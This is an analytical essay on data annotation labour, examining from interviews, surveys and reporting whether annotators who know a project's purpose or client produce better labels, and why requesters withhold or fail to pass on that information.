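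Every requester whom Miceli and Posada interviewed said that BPOs deliver better data than platforms, but this doesn't show that briefings improve labels, because BPOs differ from platforms in almost every other way too. The requesters pointed to teams that stay together through a project and to managers who can pass on corrections. BPOs also charge more, and requesters may send them different work. Workers at Alamo said that knowing more about clients and their products would help them perform better, and Miceli and Posada suggest in their summary of the study that it could produce better data. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of these studies tested it by comparing labels from a team that was told the project's purpose with labels from a team that wasn't.

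### Guessing what the client wants

In one project at the Argentine firm, the client sent almost no rules. The client, a large local company, was testing several annotation firms before choosing one, and asked each to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station. The annotators had to invent the categories. Miceli and colleagues watched three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst work through the first hour of footage. The group agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as these appeared. They had to consider whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

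The team could not answer those questions by watching the video, because several sets of categories would have been correct. They worried about what the client expected, and Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to imagine what it would value most. Miceli and Posada, who appear to describe the same job, add that the client wanted the labels in "neutral" Spanish, free of local idiom, so the team also argued about which words for vehicles the client would find neutral.

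Knowing the purpose would have ended most of the argument here. A petrol station that wants to plan its fuel deliveries needs to separate trucks from cars, while one that wants to sell more coffee might care about little except how many people stop. A list of categories from the client would also have ended most of the argument, and would have done so faster.

An Indian annotator told Wang and colleagues about a case that was almost the opposite. His team labelled roadside grass in images for self-driving cars, and the client rejected the work because they had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction that wasn't in the guidelines. The two were hard to tell apart in many of the images, and the labels had to cover every season. Knowing what the images were for, the annotator argued that the distinction was pointless where a fence stood between the road and the grass, because a self-driving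 car keeps 30 centimetres away from any object it detects and so would never reach the grass. His superiors or the client (the paper doesn't specify which) dismissed this as laziness.

He may have been wrong. The client might have wanted the model to recognise surfaces in general, including on roads without fences, and only his side of the story is on record. Still, the case shows that a worker can know a project's purpose without knowing the client's unwritten rule. Knowing the purpose did let him spot a rule that might be wasteful, as theory would predict, but his report achieved nothing because nobody took it seriously.

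This was the usual outcome among the annotators in that study. Questions went from annotators to quality checkers to team leads, and only those that nobody could resolve locally reached the client. One annotator suggested a magnifying-glass icon for enlarging small images, and the client added it to its tool. This was the only suggestion that succeeded, and it concerned the software, so it did not imply that the client's labels were wrong.

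### How workers fill the gaps

Venezuelan platform workers wrote guides for one another. The guides translated the labels into Spanish, defined them with examples, and explained when to use each one. They also gave advice on keeping accuracy scores high and avoiding bans. The worker who wrote a guide to a hate-speech task called "No Hatred" warned readers that it was based only on personal experience and that they would have to gain their own. Workers shared these guides in online groups, where they also warned each other about faulty tasks. Yolima said her groups would tell her to avoid a task if a bug marked correct answers as mistakes.

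These groups may be less typical than they seem, because Miceli and Posada recruited their Venezuelan interviewees through worker groups on Facebook and Discord, and then through those people's contacts. A worker who had only the official document and nobody to ask would have been unlikely to enter the sample.

Guides help workers but weaken one of the requester's checks. According to Miceli and Posada, the platforms' software checks workers with repeated items and gold items, and also seems to compare their answers with those of their peers. Many groups of workers wrote guides partly to keep members' answers in line with the majority. If twenty workers follow the same guide, their agreement is little evidence that their labels are correct. The guide improves everyone's labels if its author guessed the client's rule correctly, but otherwise it spreads the error and removes the disagreement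 that might have alerted the client. Requesters could also use a guide to see which of their instructions workers had trouble with, but the platforms gave workers no way to send it.

In the Indian offices, annotators turned their screens towards a neighbour when they were unsure whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back, or whether a bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe a shopping trip by an adult with three children, who ran between the aisles putting things in the basket while the adult took many of them out again. Three or four annotators worked on this one bill, each following one child through the video, and then decided together what the family had taken, although the company's records allowed for only one annotator per answer.

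The same records led workers to avoid hard items. Teju, who matched products for an online retail project, could not tell whether one product was a film or a video game. Her colleagues weren't sure either, and one advised her to skip it, because if their accuracy dropped, someone would call a meeting and lecture them. Skipping is a sensible choice for the annotator, but it misleads the client. In the worked example earlier, a worker who did not know the client's rule could raise measured accuracy from 88.5% to 95% by skipping every edge case, and the client would lose the items that most needed a decision.

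The evening report to the client would not reveal the problem either. It could mention that an annotation tool had failed for three hours, but it had no place for what annotators had noticed about the data, although some had worked on the same project for years and probably knew it better than anyone at the client did.

When there is no rule, guide or colleague to consult, workers rely on their own background. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) study this through "positionality", or how a person's social position affects the way they see and classify things. They found wide gaps between data workers' perspectives and clients' expectations. They also found unintended results, such as social biases in the data, when client instructions did not explicitly address positionality. They stress that the positions of others in the chain matter as well as those of workers.

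A project in Sofia illustrates how such a gulf can go unnoticed. The client wanted annotators to box each face in a set of phone pictures and record sex, age group and ethnicity, choosing among Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no obvious place for most people from the Middle East, where about 98% of the firm's workers came from. Yet Ali told Miceli and colleagues that the job was easy and that nobody had asked him any questions about it. He showed them how to zoom in on the skin around a person's eyes to judge whether they were over 65. He also recalled the lower age limit for "woman" as 15, when the client had written 16. The slip is trivial, but it shows that an annotator can find a task easy and still differ from the client, and two annotators might label the same face differently even if both find it obvious.

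### Whether deference shows satisfaction or dependence

Annotators at both BPOs generally shared Ali's confidence and called the labels self-evident. When in doubt, they asked a superior, and the client had the final say. Eva said her firm usually obeyed clients because their interpretation was usually the one that made sense, and most of Alamo's workers said much the same.

Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that then seem natural. On this view, annotators accept arbitrary categories because they have come to take both the categories and the client's right to choose them for granted. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2021), a commentary, argues more generally that researchers should look past biased individuals to the labour conditions and corporate interests behind a dataset. This approach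 usefully corrects research that treats annotators mainly as a source of error, but it helps less in interpreting a particular worker's silence. If complaints are taken as evidence that clients impose their categories, and silence as evidence that workers have come to see this as natural, then nothing a worker says could count against the theory.

Some of this deference arises simply because workers know that the client often decides what counts as correct. Elisabeth, the Argentine reviewer, was once entirely sure of her reading of some instructions until the client told her that it was all wrong. She concluded that she had been mistaken and that the correction had put the team back on track. Several annotators at the two BPOs wanted more direction from clients. They said that work was easier with clear instructions and fewer labels, and the freedom of the petrol-station project overwhelmed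 some of them.

Fear of the employer does not fully explain the Argentine workers' deference either. They had organised to win permanent contracts with a fixed salary and benefits, and in 2019 they were negotiating for home working and a better health plan, so they could presumably also have complained about labels. But they had few other job options. Alamo deliberately recruits from poor neighbourhoods, and a project manager said that it preferred not to hire applicants who seemed able to find work elsewhere. Nati compared her job with a time when both she and her mother, a cleaner, had been out of work, and was glad to have a desk and a future. Her satisfaction is believable, but it does not show that she had all the information she needed. Her colleagues wanted to know more about clients, which suggests that they lacked some of the information they needed.

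The Bulgarian interviews are harder to interpret. Eva proposed the interviewees. Several had limited English and gave simplified answers, and some spoke through a colleague who translated. An annotator with a complaint about the firm might well have kept it to herself. Anna, an intern assessing the firm's social impact, gave two reasons for the lack of questions about race and gender labels: staff found the subject too complicated to explain across languages, and the refugees showed little open curiosity about it. She also suspected that clients would prefer a firm that didn't ask too many questions.

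For the platform workers, dependence is the better explanation. Olivia, a Tasksource worker with diabetes, paid for her own insulin, was afraid to go out to work during the pandemic, and had no other income. Carolina, who worked on Clickrating, said she could not be selective about tasks because the platform offered so few in Venezuela. These workers noticed mistakes in instructions and software and discussed them freely with one another, but did not raise them with the people who could have fixed them. Fear of a ban and the lack of any channel for feedback would each explain this, and the interviews do not show how much each contributed. If fear is the main cause, adding a feedback button would change little unless workers could use it without risking their accounts.

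The requesters in Wang and colleagues' study knew little about who the annotators were, how companies had trained them, or how they did the work. Only two of the twelve requesters thought contact with annotators was unnecessary, while a larger number said that knowing how people produced the data improves its quality. Yet only one requester's company told annotators how much their labels had improved its model.

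## Surveys and workers' own accounts

A few dozen interviews can show that some workers lack information, but not how many do or which information they most want. Surveys give a better idea of both, although the two below cover only people who chose to respond.

### What MTurk workers wanted to know

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked MTurk workers about language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They first read workers' posts on Reddit to find out what was in dispute, then posted a ten-minute questionnaire on MTurk that paid $2.50. Respondents needed at least 100 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate. The first 207 people to respond, all in the United States, did so within a week. The researchers dropped 59 responses as spam or incomplete, which leaves 148, although nearly all their percentages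 fit a total of 152.

For 26.3% of respondents, difficulty in understanding a task influenced whether they started it, and for 31.6% it influenced how much effort they put in. The second figure doesn't show whether effort rose or fell, since a confusing task may make one worker slow down and another give up. More respondents, 73.0%, said that a bonus would make them try harder. When respondents ranked six qualities that make a requester seem reasonable and reliable, pay came first and clear instructions second. One respondent complained that requesters skimp on examples or give only "super basic, obvious" ones, much as Gonzalo had said of his hate-speech task.

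The respondents often found subjective ratings confusing. When asked what extra information would have helped, many chose more than one answer: 69.1% chose the purpose of the question, 50.0% chose context, and 34.9% chose the platform where the labels would be used.

It is unclear how respondents understood "the purpose of the question". Someone rating how angry a message sounds might want to know whether the requester cares about tone or threats (client expectations), or that the ratings will train a filter for a children's game (project purpose). The option about the platform is closer to the second meaning, and only half as many people chose it. Huang and colleagues read the answers as support for telling workers how the labels will be used, and conclude that doing so significantly helps them provide good annotations. But the survey didn't compare labelling with and without that information,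 so the answers show only that workers expect it to help.

Workers also gave up nothing to get the extra information. They might choose differently if they had to pick between a statement of purpose and three more examples, or accept a cent less per item to see the purpose. People who annotate medical images for a living, whose views on instructions another survey covers, may also want different things from people who do small tasks on MTurk.

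A few odd answers are reason for some caution about the rest. 70.4% said they earned more on MTurk than they could elsewhere, although earlier research had put median earnings there at $1.77 an hour. About half said they would answer untruthfully if asked their age. Workers have less reason to lie about wanting better examples, but some may have been answering without reading carefully.

The dishonesty about age suggests that not explaining a task's purpose can affect data in ways unrelated to labelling rules. In some tasks workers supply personal information, and 79.6% of respondents said they would answer untruthfully if a question seemed to violate their privacy. A requester might collect ages to check that its raters are a fair cross-section of adults. If it doesn't explain this, and workers suspect that it is building a marketing list, it will get false ages. Huang and colleagues recommend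 briefly explaining why each personal question matters, which is probably the easiest use of a purpose statement anyone has proposed.

### A union survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers people whose work is closer to today's chatbots. For the study, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

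| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| Metrics for staying in good standing | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
| Training | Highly effective 15%, moderately effective 49%, not effective 36% |
| Tasks assigned without adequate training | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least once a month 37%, never 13% |
| Time targets (69% of respondents had them) | More than half of those with targets said they were often too short for accurate work |

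According to the summary, 87% of respondents "regularly" get tasks for which they lack training. That figure counts everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37% who answered "sometimes". Every week, 46% face the problem. The question about metrics seems to have offered one favourable answer and two unfavourable ones, so a worker who found the metrics mostly clear would have had to call them "somewhat unclear". The share who chose "very unclear", 36%, is safer to quote.

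People with a grievance are also more likely to answer a questionnaire that a union is passing around. If half of all workers found the metrics unclear, those workers would have to be about six times as likely to respond as everyone else to produce the reported 86%. Self-selection would therefore have to be very strong for that result to be consistent with most workers finding the metrics clear, although the wording of the answers is a separate problem. The figure on training is more sensitive to self-selection. If workers with that complaint were three times as likely to respond, the true share behind the 46% would be about 22%.

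Many of the complaints came from people who knew the client and the product. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results at Telus, explained that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and that he ranks the results by how well they meet the user's needs. Few of the annotators in the field studies could have described their project so well. But the survey's respondents lacked the standard for their own work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to rate chatbot answers with 97% accuracy, using documents that did not cover the range of those answers. A few gold items that depend on unwritten rules could make that target impossible to meet.

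A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. No worker can know that figure, but a vendor could estimate it by sorting a sample of rejected items into those that broke a written rule and those that no rule covered.

Workers who disputed a judgement did not always get a hearing. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for training chatbots, was a business expert whose answers were marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. Managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of pursuing an appeal. Such appeals were the client's best chance of learning that a reviewer had misjudged something. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google cut off a similar source of information in late 2024, when it stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised content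 they lacked the expertise to judge and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

Some of the errors have little to do with what workers are told. A Telus worker described being paid for five minutes to check that a video, which might last three hours, broke no rules. More than 60% of respondents skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time target was too short. Explaining a project's purpose would not fix the lack of time, so an experiment on such explanations would have to give every group the same amount of time.

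Workers are often not paid for the time they spend reading instructions. Among independent contractors, 56% said they received no pay for training. A first-person account in The Spinoff describes projects on which workers could only accept a lower rate, prepare without pay or submit a low-quality task. A requester who adds ten pages of context to such a project is asking for unpaid work, and many workers will probably skim it.

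### Professionals hired to train chatbots

AI companies increasingly recruit people with degrees and professional experience, but these workers may not be told more than other data workers. Carla McCanna, a journalism graduate, told Nieman Lab that a recruiter for Outlier had offered her a role as a writing expert, "training AI models to optimize accuracy and efficiency". That description gives a purpose, but it would fit almost any data job and could not help her choose between two answers.

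The fullest account of this workforce is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), written for The Verge with New York Magazine and based on more than 30 interviews. The article also circulates in translation and under the title *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, so the same interviewees can be counted more than once.

One worker, referred to as Katya, had moved into content marketing but found that AI had automated much of the work. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, hired her after an AI program interviewed her on camera. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote sample chatbot requests, each with an ideal answer and a rubric. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and did not tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

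Katya enjoyed the work anyway and found the pay very good. She was upset that Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her account is good evidence of secrecy, but it doesn't show that secrecy made her careless. She may also have needed less guidance from the client than an image annotator does, because a writer who composes both the answer and the criteria for judging it applies her own standard, while someone drawing boxes around cyclists has to apply the client's.

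Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to slowed-down clips of conversation and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. In many clips someone murmured "huh" or "I see" to a chatbot, so he assumed the project was meant to make chatbots converse more naturally, but he did not know. If he was right, those murmurs might be the most important sounds in the clip, because a chatbot should probably keep talking through them, but they might be noise if the client wanted tidy transcripts. One line in the instructions on how to mark a murmur would be as useful here as an explanation of the product.

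Workers who asked for guidance did not always get it. Chris, a reality-TV producer, said that when people clearly explained a problem in the project's Slack channel, managers might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and tell them to use their judgement. He pointed out that poor judgement could get them fired. He began switching off the company's time-tracking software while he read instructions, to meet his targets. Lawyers, designers and scientists told Dzieza that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions.

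Other workers had better experiences. Those who joined Mercor during its early recruiting drive said it paid well and gave them human supervisors who could answer questions. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Fowler describes getting a detailed "bible" of rules and live help from reviewers. Yet she lost her place on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to the excerpt in Longreads. Her account suggests that workers can get good instructions and still have insecure work, so a complaint about one shouldn't count as evidence about the other.

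Mercor's replies mostly concern the insecurity of the work. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project-based contract work can extend, pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. The company told Fowler's publisher that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. That is a reasonable answer to part of Katya's story. Mercor did not dispute in either reply that workers don't know who the client is.

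Most of the workers Dzieza interviewed asked him to use pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, so readers cannot check their stories, and a company can hardly answer an accusation about someone it cannot identify. Thirty accounts are also weak evidence of the typical experience at a firm that claims to have around 30,000 professionals working each week. They are better evidence that a practice exists, particularly when documents support them. Dzieza quotes a Mercor agreement that lets workers describe their job only in broad terms, such as improving models "for a top AI lab". Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that people read ChatGPT users' chats, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Katya had to infer something similar about her second project, in which she rated what looked like real users in Malaysia and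 Vietnam practising their English.

### Purpose as a condition of consent

Workers may also want to know what a job is for so they can refuse it. The best-documented case is Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to build software that would help Air Force analysts sort through thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. In October 2017 Google, which was working on the project, sent satellite images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a platform later renamed Figure Eight. Workers there marked buildings, vehicles and trees. Such tasks could pay as little as $1 an hour in the industry.

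Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, told The Intercept (2019) that the company's workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said customers could choose to identify themselves but mostly stayed anonymous. This on-the-record admission from the company is stronger evidence than pseudonymous complaints. Pleskow also said he knew of no discontent among the workers after news of the work came out.

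Several of Google's own employees, by contrast, resigned over the Maven contract, and others openly challenged the company's leadership. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. The platform workers could not have objected in 2017 because they had not heard of the project. Knowledge was not the only difference between the two groups, since Google's employees also had more secure jobs and could organise.

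Maven matters because it raises the question of whether workers can consent to work whose purpose they aren't told. There is no sign that the secrecy made the labels worse. The work began to show results within about a month, as engineers improved the guidelines, and a person can outline a building correctly without knowing who will look at it. If anything, Maven supports the view that good guidelines are enough for simple objects.

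A former Figure Eight worker told The Intercept that tasks usually came with a reason, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it. A reason of that kind would also have been true of Maven. What workers need to know to label accurately can therefore differ from what they need to know to consent. Knowing that the system will brake a van helps a worker label the man beside the bicycle, but the name of the van's maker is irrelevant to that task. Who will use the system, and for what, may matter most to someone deciding whether to mark buildings in aerial photographs. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, argued that workers have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial.

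Krystal Kauffman worked out part of a task's purpose from its instructions. In *Done Data Work?* (2026), she recalls labelling satellite and aerial pictures on MTurk for a requester called GeoHIVE. For several years she looked for cranes, whales and Galápagos tortoises, and she enjoyed the work as a trained geologist. Then GeoHIVE asked her to mark border crossings in a desert, with footpaths and lone tyre tracks as examples. She found them easy to spot, completed a few sets at 25 to 65 cents each, and stopped because she suspected someone would use the labels to catch people. GeoHIVE turned out to belong to Maxar, a satellite company with contracts from the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

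Kauffman acknowledges that she never learned what her labels were for and that the project may have been harmless. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) leaves a similar uncertainty. It reports that Appen, a large data-work company that tells its workers little about the purpose of their tasks, had held $17 million in US military contracts. The headline says that workers in Africa helped the military, but the summary says only that they "may have been" working on those contracts. Secrecy makes the headline's claim hard to prove, and it also keeps workers who did no military work from being sure that they didn't.

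Workers may lack the information they need to consent to a task's content, as well as to its eventual use. Dzieza describes a lawsuit, filed in December 2025, which alleges that a man discovered only after accepting a Mercor project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. He risked losing access to the platform if he abandoned the project.

Kauffman proposes a box that workers could tick to exclude themselves from weapons and surveillance projects, much as platforms already exclude workers from tasks for not owning an iPhone. Clients could stay anonymous, but requesters would have to classify their own projects honestly, and one mapping footpaths in a desert might well choose "geography". Workers would also have to be able to afford to turn down the work. Many US data workers can already opt out of violent or sexual material, but 11% of those in the CWA survey said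 they would be fired if they did not sign the consent form for it. One Telus worker said that opting out might leave no tasks at all.

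## Why requesters withhold or fail to pass on information

Data workers can report what information they weren't given, but they usually have to guess why. The client may be withholding it, or may never have decided what it wanted. Three studies of the people who order and manage data work help distinguish these cases.

In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 US requesters, 38 of whom needed data for research and 14 for commercial products. Nearly all had used MTurk. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks involving material such as hate speech or violence about how they decide whether to warn workers. Sixteen of them worked in industry. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers in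 North America, nine of whom had managed annotation projects.

None of the three studies was designed to examine why requesters keep quiet about a project's purpose. Qian and colleagues studied warnings, which are part of the terms of the work. Harvey and colleagues studied how teams write rules and check labels, and Rothschild and colleagues studied how requesters picture and screen workers. Most participants were recruited through social media, referrals or professional contacts, and few seem to have been clients of BPOs, so the interviews provide little evidence about the largest buyers.

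### Withholding on purpose

The reason task designers explained most fully for telling workers less was fear of influencing their answers. One academic, whose workers labelled bias in job advertisements, wanted them to know the general subject but no details that might shape their responses. Another described collecting people's concerns about sensitive topics while telling them only that the study was gathering opinions about a computer system.

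That second case is the clearest example in the three studies of a requester hiding a purpose from workers. Hiding it is defensible if the study needs spontaneous reactions, for the reasons Orne gave, but fear of steering workers is a much weaker reason when the client has already decided what they should look for.

Warnings can also change who does the work. Two designers said that extensive screening or disclosure could shrink the pool of workers and delay a project. One of them also avoided screening questions to avoid excluding marginalised people. The worry is reasonable, because if a warning drives away everyone who has been bullied, only people who haven't been bullied will label bullying. But leaving out the warning may not keep those workers either, since someone who finds the material unbearable can quit halfway. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end, so people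 who left early had no chance to explain why. One designer adapted a survey tool to show a form whenever a worker tried to leave.

Other designers thought that being candid with workers improved the data. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, and guessed that the workers were avoiding painful memories. Another believed that clear information made people more interested in a task and less inclined to guess. These are impressions, and neither designer described comparing warned and unwarned workers on the same task.

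Neither Qian and colleagues nor Harvey and colleagues quote anyone who kept information from workers to protect a product's trade secrets. That may only reflect who volunteers for interviews, since people working on unreleased products are unlikely to discuss them with academics.

### Confidentiality agreements and subcontracting

Contracts and companies' actions are better evidence of commercial secrecy. For example, the Argentine BPO's non-disclosure agreement (NDA) kept managers from fully explaining the fake-ID project to their staff.

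*Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) draws on a year spent mapping data-work platforms. Projects on these platforms commonly have a nickname and a brief description but no named client, and workers often have to sign an NDA when they accept a task. One project on the Telus platform, "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. Dias could not find out who wanted the videos.

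Confidentiality rules also limit what workers can tell one another. Appen's terms forbid them to discuss confidential information in groups or chats outside the company's own channels, and according to Dias the training materials are confidential. Taken literally, such a rule would ban guides like those Venezuelan workers wrote to make sense of unclear tasks. A rule meant to keep information from competitors can therefore cut workers off from their best source of clarification. Dias did her reporting partly by joining workers' groups, so not everyone obeys the rule. Some content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria were not given copies of their own NDAs, and it took requests under the European Union's data-protection law to obtain them.

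In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research organisation SOMO in March 2026, Silva traced the intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Silva found at least 30 intermediaries, 18 of them working for Amazon, using media reports, union statements and company publications. Despite its title, the analysis does not examine the clauses of any contract between the five companies and their vendors.

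Customers of Amazon's cloud marketplace can hire labelling vendors that Amazon has screened. Amazon says in its promotional material that the screening covers security and whether the vendor's employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that it covers working conditions.

Companies seem to take the risk of leaks seriously. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, a large data-work company. Google quickly said it would stop working with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about its strategy, priorities and data. Google's business was reportedly worth $150 million to Scale, about a fifth of its income. A vendor that handles thousands of a client's tasks can work out what the client is building, but an annotator with one task sees very little. Google's decision therefore supports choosing vendors carefully more than it supports telling annotators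 nothing, although annotators who compare notes could infer a good deal.

Requesters withhold some information deliberately, but subcontracting also causes information to be lost by accident. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, which leaves workers seeking answers from firms that may not have an office. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) attributes the lack of accountability to companies dividing AI production among firms in different countries.

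Vendors also have a commercial reason not to pass on awkward questions. According to Silva, a single client sometimes provides 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, and large clients can easily switch to another vendor. This fits the suspicion of Anna, the intern in Sofia, that clients would prefer a firm that didn't ask too much.

### Information lost through neglect

Many gaps exist because the requester has not decided what it wants. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualised a woman. People in court interrupt each other constantly, so the researcher's team couldn't agree whether a remark that came up three times in one exchange should count once or three times. They chose to label longer passages, which improved agreement between coders but hid the repetition, even though a claim probably affects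 listeners more if they hear it five times than if they hear it once. Six of the ten interviewees had struggled to choose how much text or data a label should cover. An annotator who finds the instructions on such a project unclear may have found a question that the requester can't answer either.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the instructions lack the information needed to choose a label, from impossibility, where the data lacks that information. The missing rule about the man beside the bicycle creates ambiguity. If there were a rule and it depended on whether he had just been riding, an annotator could not choose a label from a single still and would need the video. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as worker error and refused to pay for large amounts of work, which resolves neither ambiguity nor impossibility.

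Requesters rarely test their instructions on strangers. Among those who told Rothschild and colleagues how they estimated the time a task would take, 12 made a rough guess, nine asked people in their own lab to try it, and three ran a formal pilot with workers. Lab colleagues are a poor substitute for workers because they share the requester's unwritten assumptions and may miss gaps that would stop an outsider. Most requesters had also learned the job informally. Seventeen had learned from colleagues, 15 from web searches and seven without any instructions.

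Eight of the ten researchers in Harvey and colleagues' study informally checked whether a sample of finished labels seemed right, but did not record these checks. Only one described testing the labelling scheme itself, by having people who knew the underlying theory rate each label for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory. Without records, the reasons for a correction are easily lost. Six interviewees had trouble reusing existing data and guidelines, including some they had helped to create.

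When results were poor, many of the requesters in Rothschild and colleagues' study blamed "bad actors". Some workers do click at random, but some requesters also rejected answers that differed from the majority's. A requester who treats every unusual label as cheating won't look for a rule missing from the instructions. One of the task designers in Qian and colleagues' study had stopped collecting feedback, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints whenever a form asked for them.

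Responsibility for the document is often unclear too. One industry designer reused a supervisor's template unchanged, including its warning. Another said there would be no consequences for ignoring their company's policy on informing workers. Only one described a department that reviewed every part of a task before launch.

The table counts the interviewees whom the papers identify with each reason. The counts are minimums, since others may have agreed without being cited.

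| Reason information was missing | Type | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Details might steer or distort answers | Deliberate | 3 of 23 (Qian and colleagues) |
| Disclosure or screening might shrink the pool of workers | Deliberate | 2 of 23 (Qian and colleagues) |
| No penalty for failing to inform workers | Neglect | 1 of 23 (Qian and colleagues) |
| Instructions did not settle the label | Mostly neglect | 7 of 10 (Harvey and colleagues) |
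| Team struggled to decide what unit to label | Neglect | 6 of 10 (Harvey and colleagues) |
| Complete guidelines would be too long to read | Deliberate, but not secret | 1 of 10 (Harvey and colleagues) |

The two groups answered different questions, so their answers can't establish that neglect is more common than secrecy. Still, unclear rules came up in most of the interviews about labelling, and no interviewee attributed them to trade secrets.

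### What published instructions can show

Outsiders can seldom see the instructions workers received, so they turn to what requesters publish. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers on language technology, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers released their guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and mentioned training the annotators for 18.7%, but stated where the annotators came from for 90.4%.

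The figure for guidelines is uncertain. Human coders were supposed to count guidelines as released only if someone could realistically repeat the work with them, and two people coding the same task agreed on this only 66% of the time. The model's prompt was looser in one respect, since even a dead link to guidelines counted. The search also favoured papers that mention annotation prominently, so the share in the whole field may well be lower.

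More importantly, workers may have received instructions that nobody published. The damaged-car client in Sofia, for example, gave annotators detailed instructions but wanted the labels kept private. An audit like this one would record such a project as having no released guidelines. Conversely, a paper may print the final version of a document when most of the annotators worked from an early draft. Kunilovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that a practice missing from a paper may still have taken place. The 34.1% figure therefore measures how often readers can check the rules, not how many annotators lacked them. The same caution applies to missing instructions in medical-imaging competitions.

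AI companies have published less about their recent work. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba on how they train chatbots to behave as intended. The companies mostly described how raters compared answers, and gave limited information about how they selected and trained the raters. They did not disclose how they had collected human feedback for recent models. They also rarely specified which goal takes priority when two conflict, which a rater needs to know when choosing between a helpful but risky answer and a safe but useless one. The companies may have told raters privately or left the decision to them.

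### What requesters have promised

In 2022, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several large AI developers, published guidelines for buying data work. It asks companies to pay at least a local living wage, run a pilot before a project starts, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions, and set up regular communication channels. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked with the Partnership to build the recommendations into its procedures, and the Partnership published a case study of the process.

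Two of these five promises would directly address the neglect that requesters described. A pilot with real workers exposes rules that only the requester's colleagues understand, and a channel for questions helps with the cases that the pilot misses. None of the five promises is about telling workers what their labels are for, so a company could keep them all without revealing the purpose.

It is hard to know whether companies keep such promises. Silva notes that Google has adopted guidelines for sourcing data work ethically, and that Microsoft has assessed the human-rights risks in its AI supply chain and found low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions. But the companies disclose so little about vendors and oversight that Silva considers it nearly impossible to tell whether the commitments mean much in practice. The research network Fairwork has scored four of the 30 intermediaries on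 working conditions, and all four got less than 5 out of 10. The scores cover matters such as pay and freedom of association, so they are only indirect evidence about the instructions workers receive.

Silva also cites media reports that cast doubt on the promise of open communication. According to these reports, workers at GlobalLogic who were improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs in September 2025 after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Complaining about pay is different from reporting a bad rule, but colleagues who saw this happen might reasonably have kept quiet about both. A company could demonstrate compliance without revealing a product by publishing how many of its projects began with a pilot, how many questions annotators sent, and how often an answer changed the instructions.

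A checklist used in academic research is a modest precedent for voluntary rules. The main language technology conferences introduced it in 2022, and it asks authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate gain in reporting, which had already been improving and improved more slowly afterwards.

### Describing the purpose without naming the client

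Much of the secrecy protects the client's identity and plans, while most of the information that helps annotators is about the product and its errors. A requester could describe the street-image task in several ways.

| What workers are told | Use for labelling | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The labels will improve an AI system | None | Nothing |
| Missing a person is much worse than drawing an unnecessary box | Shows which way to err when in doubt | Very little |
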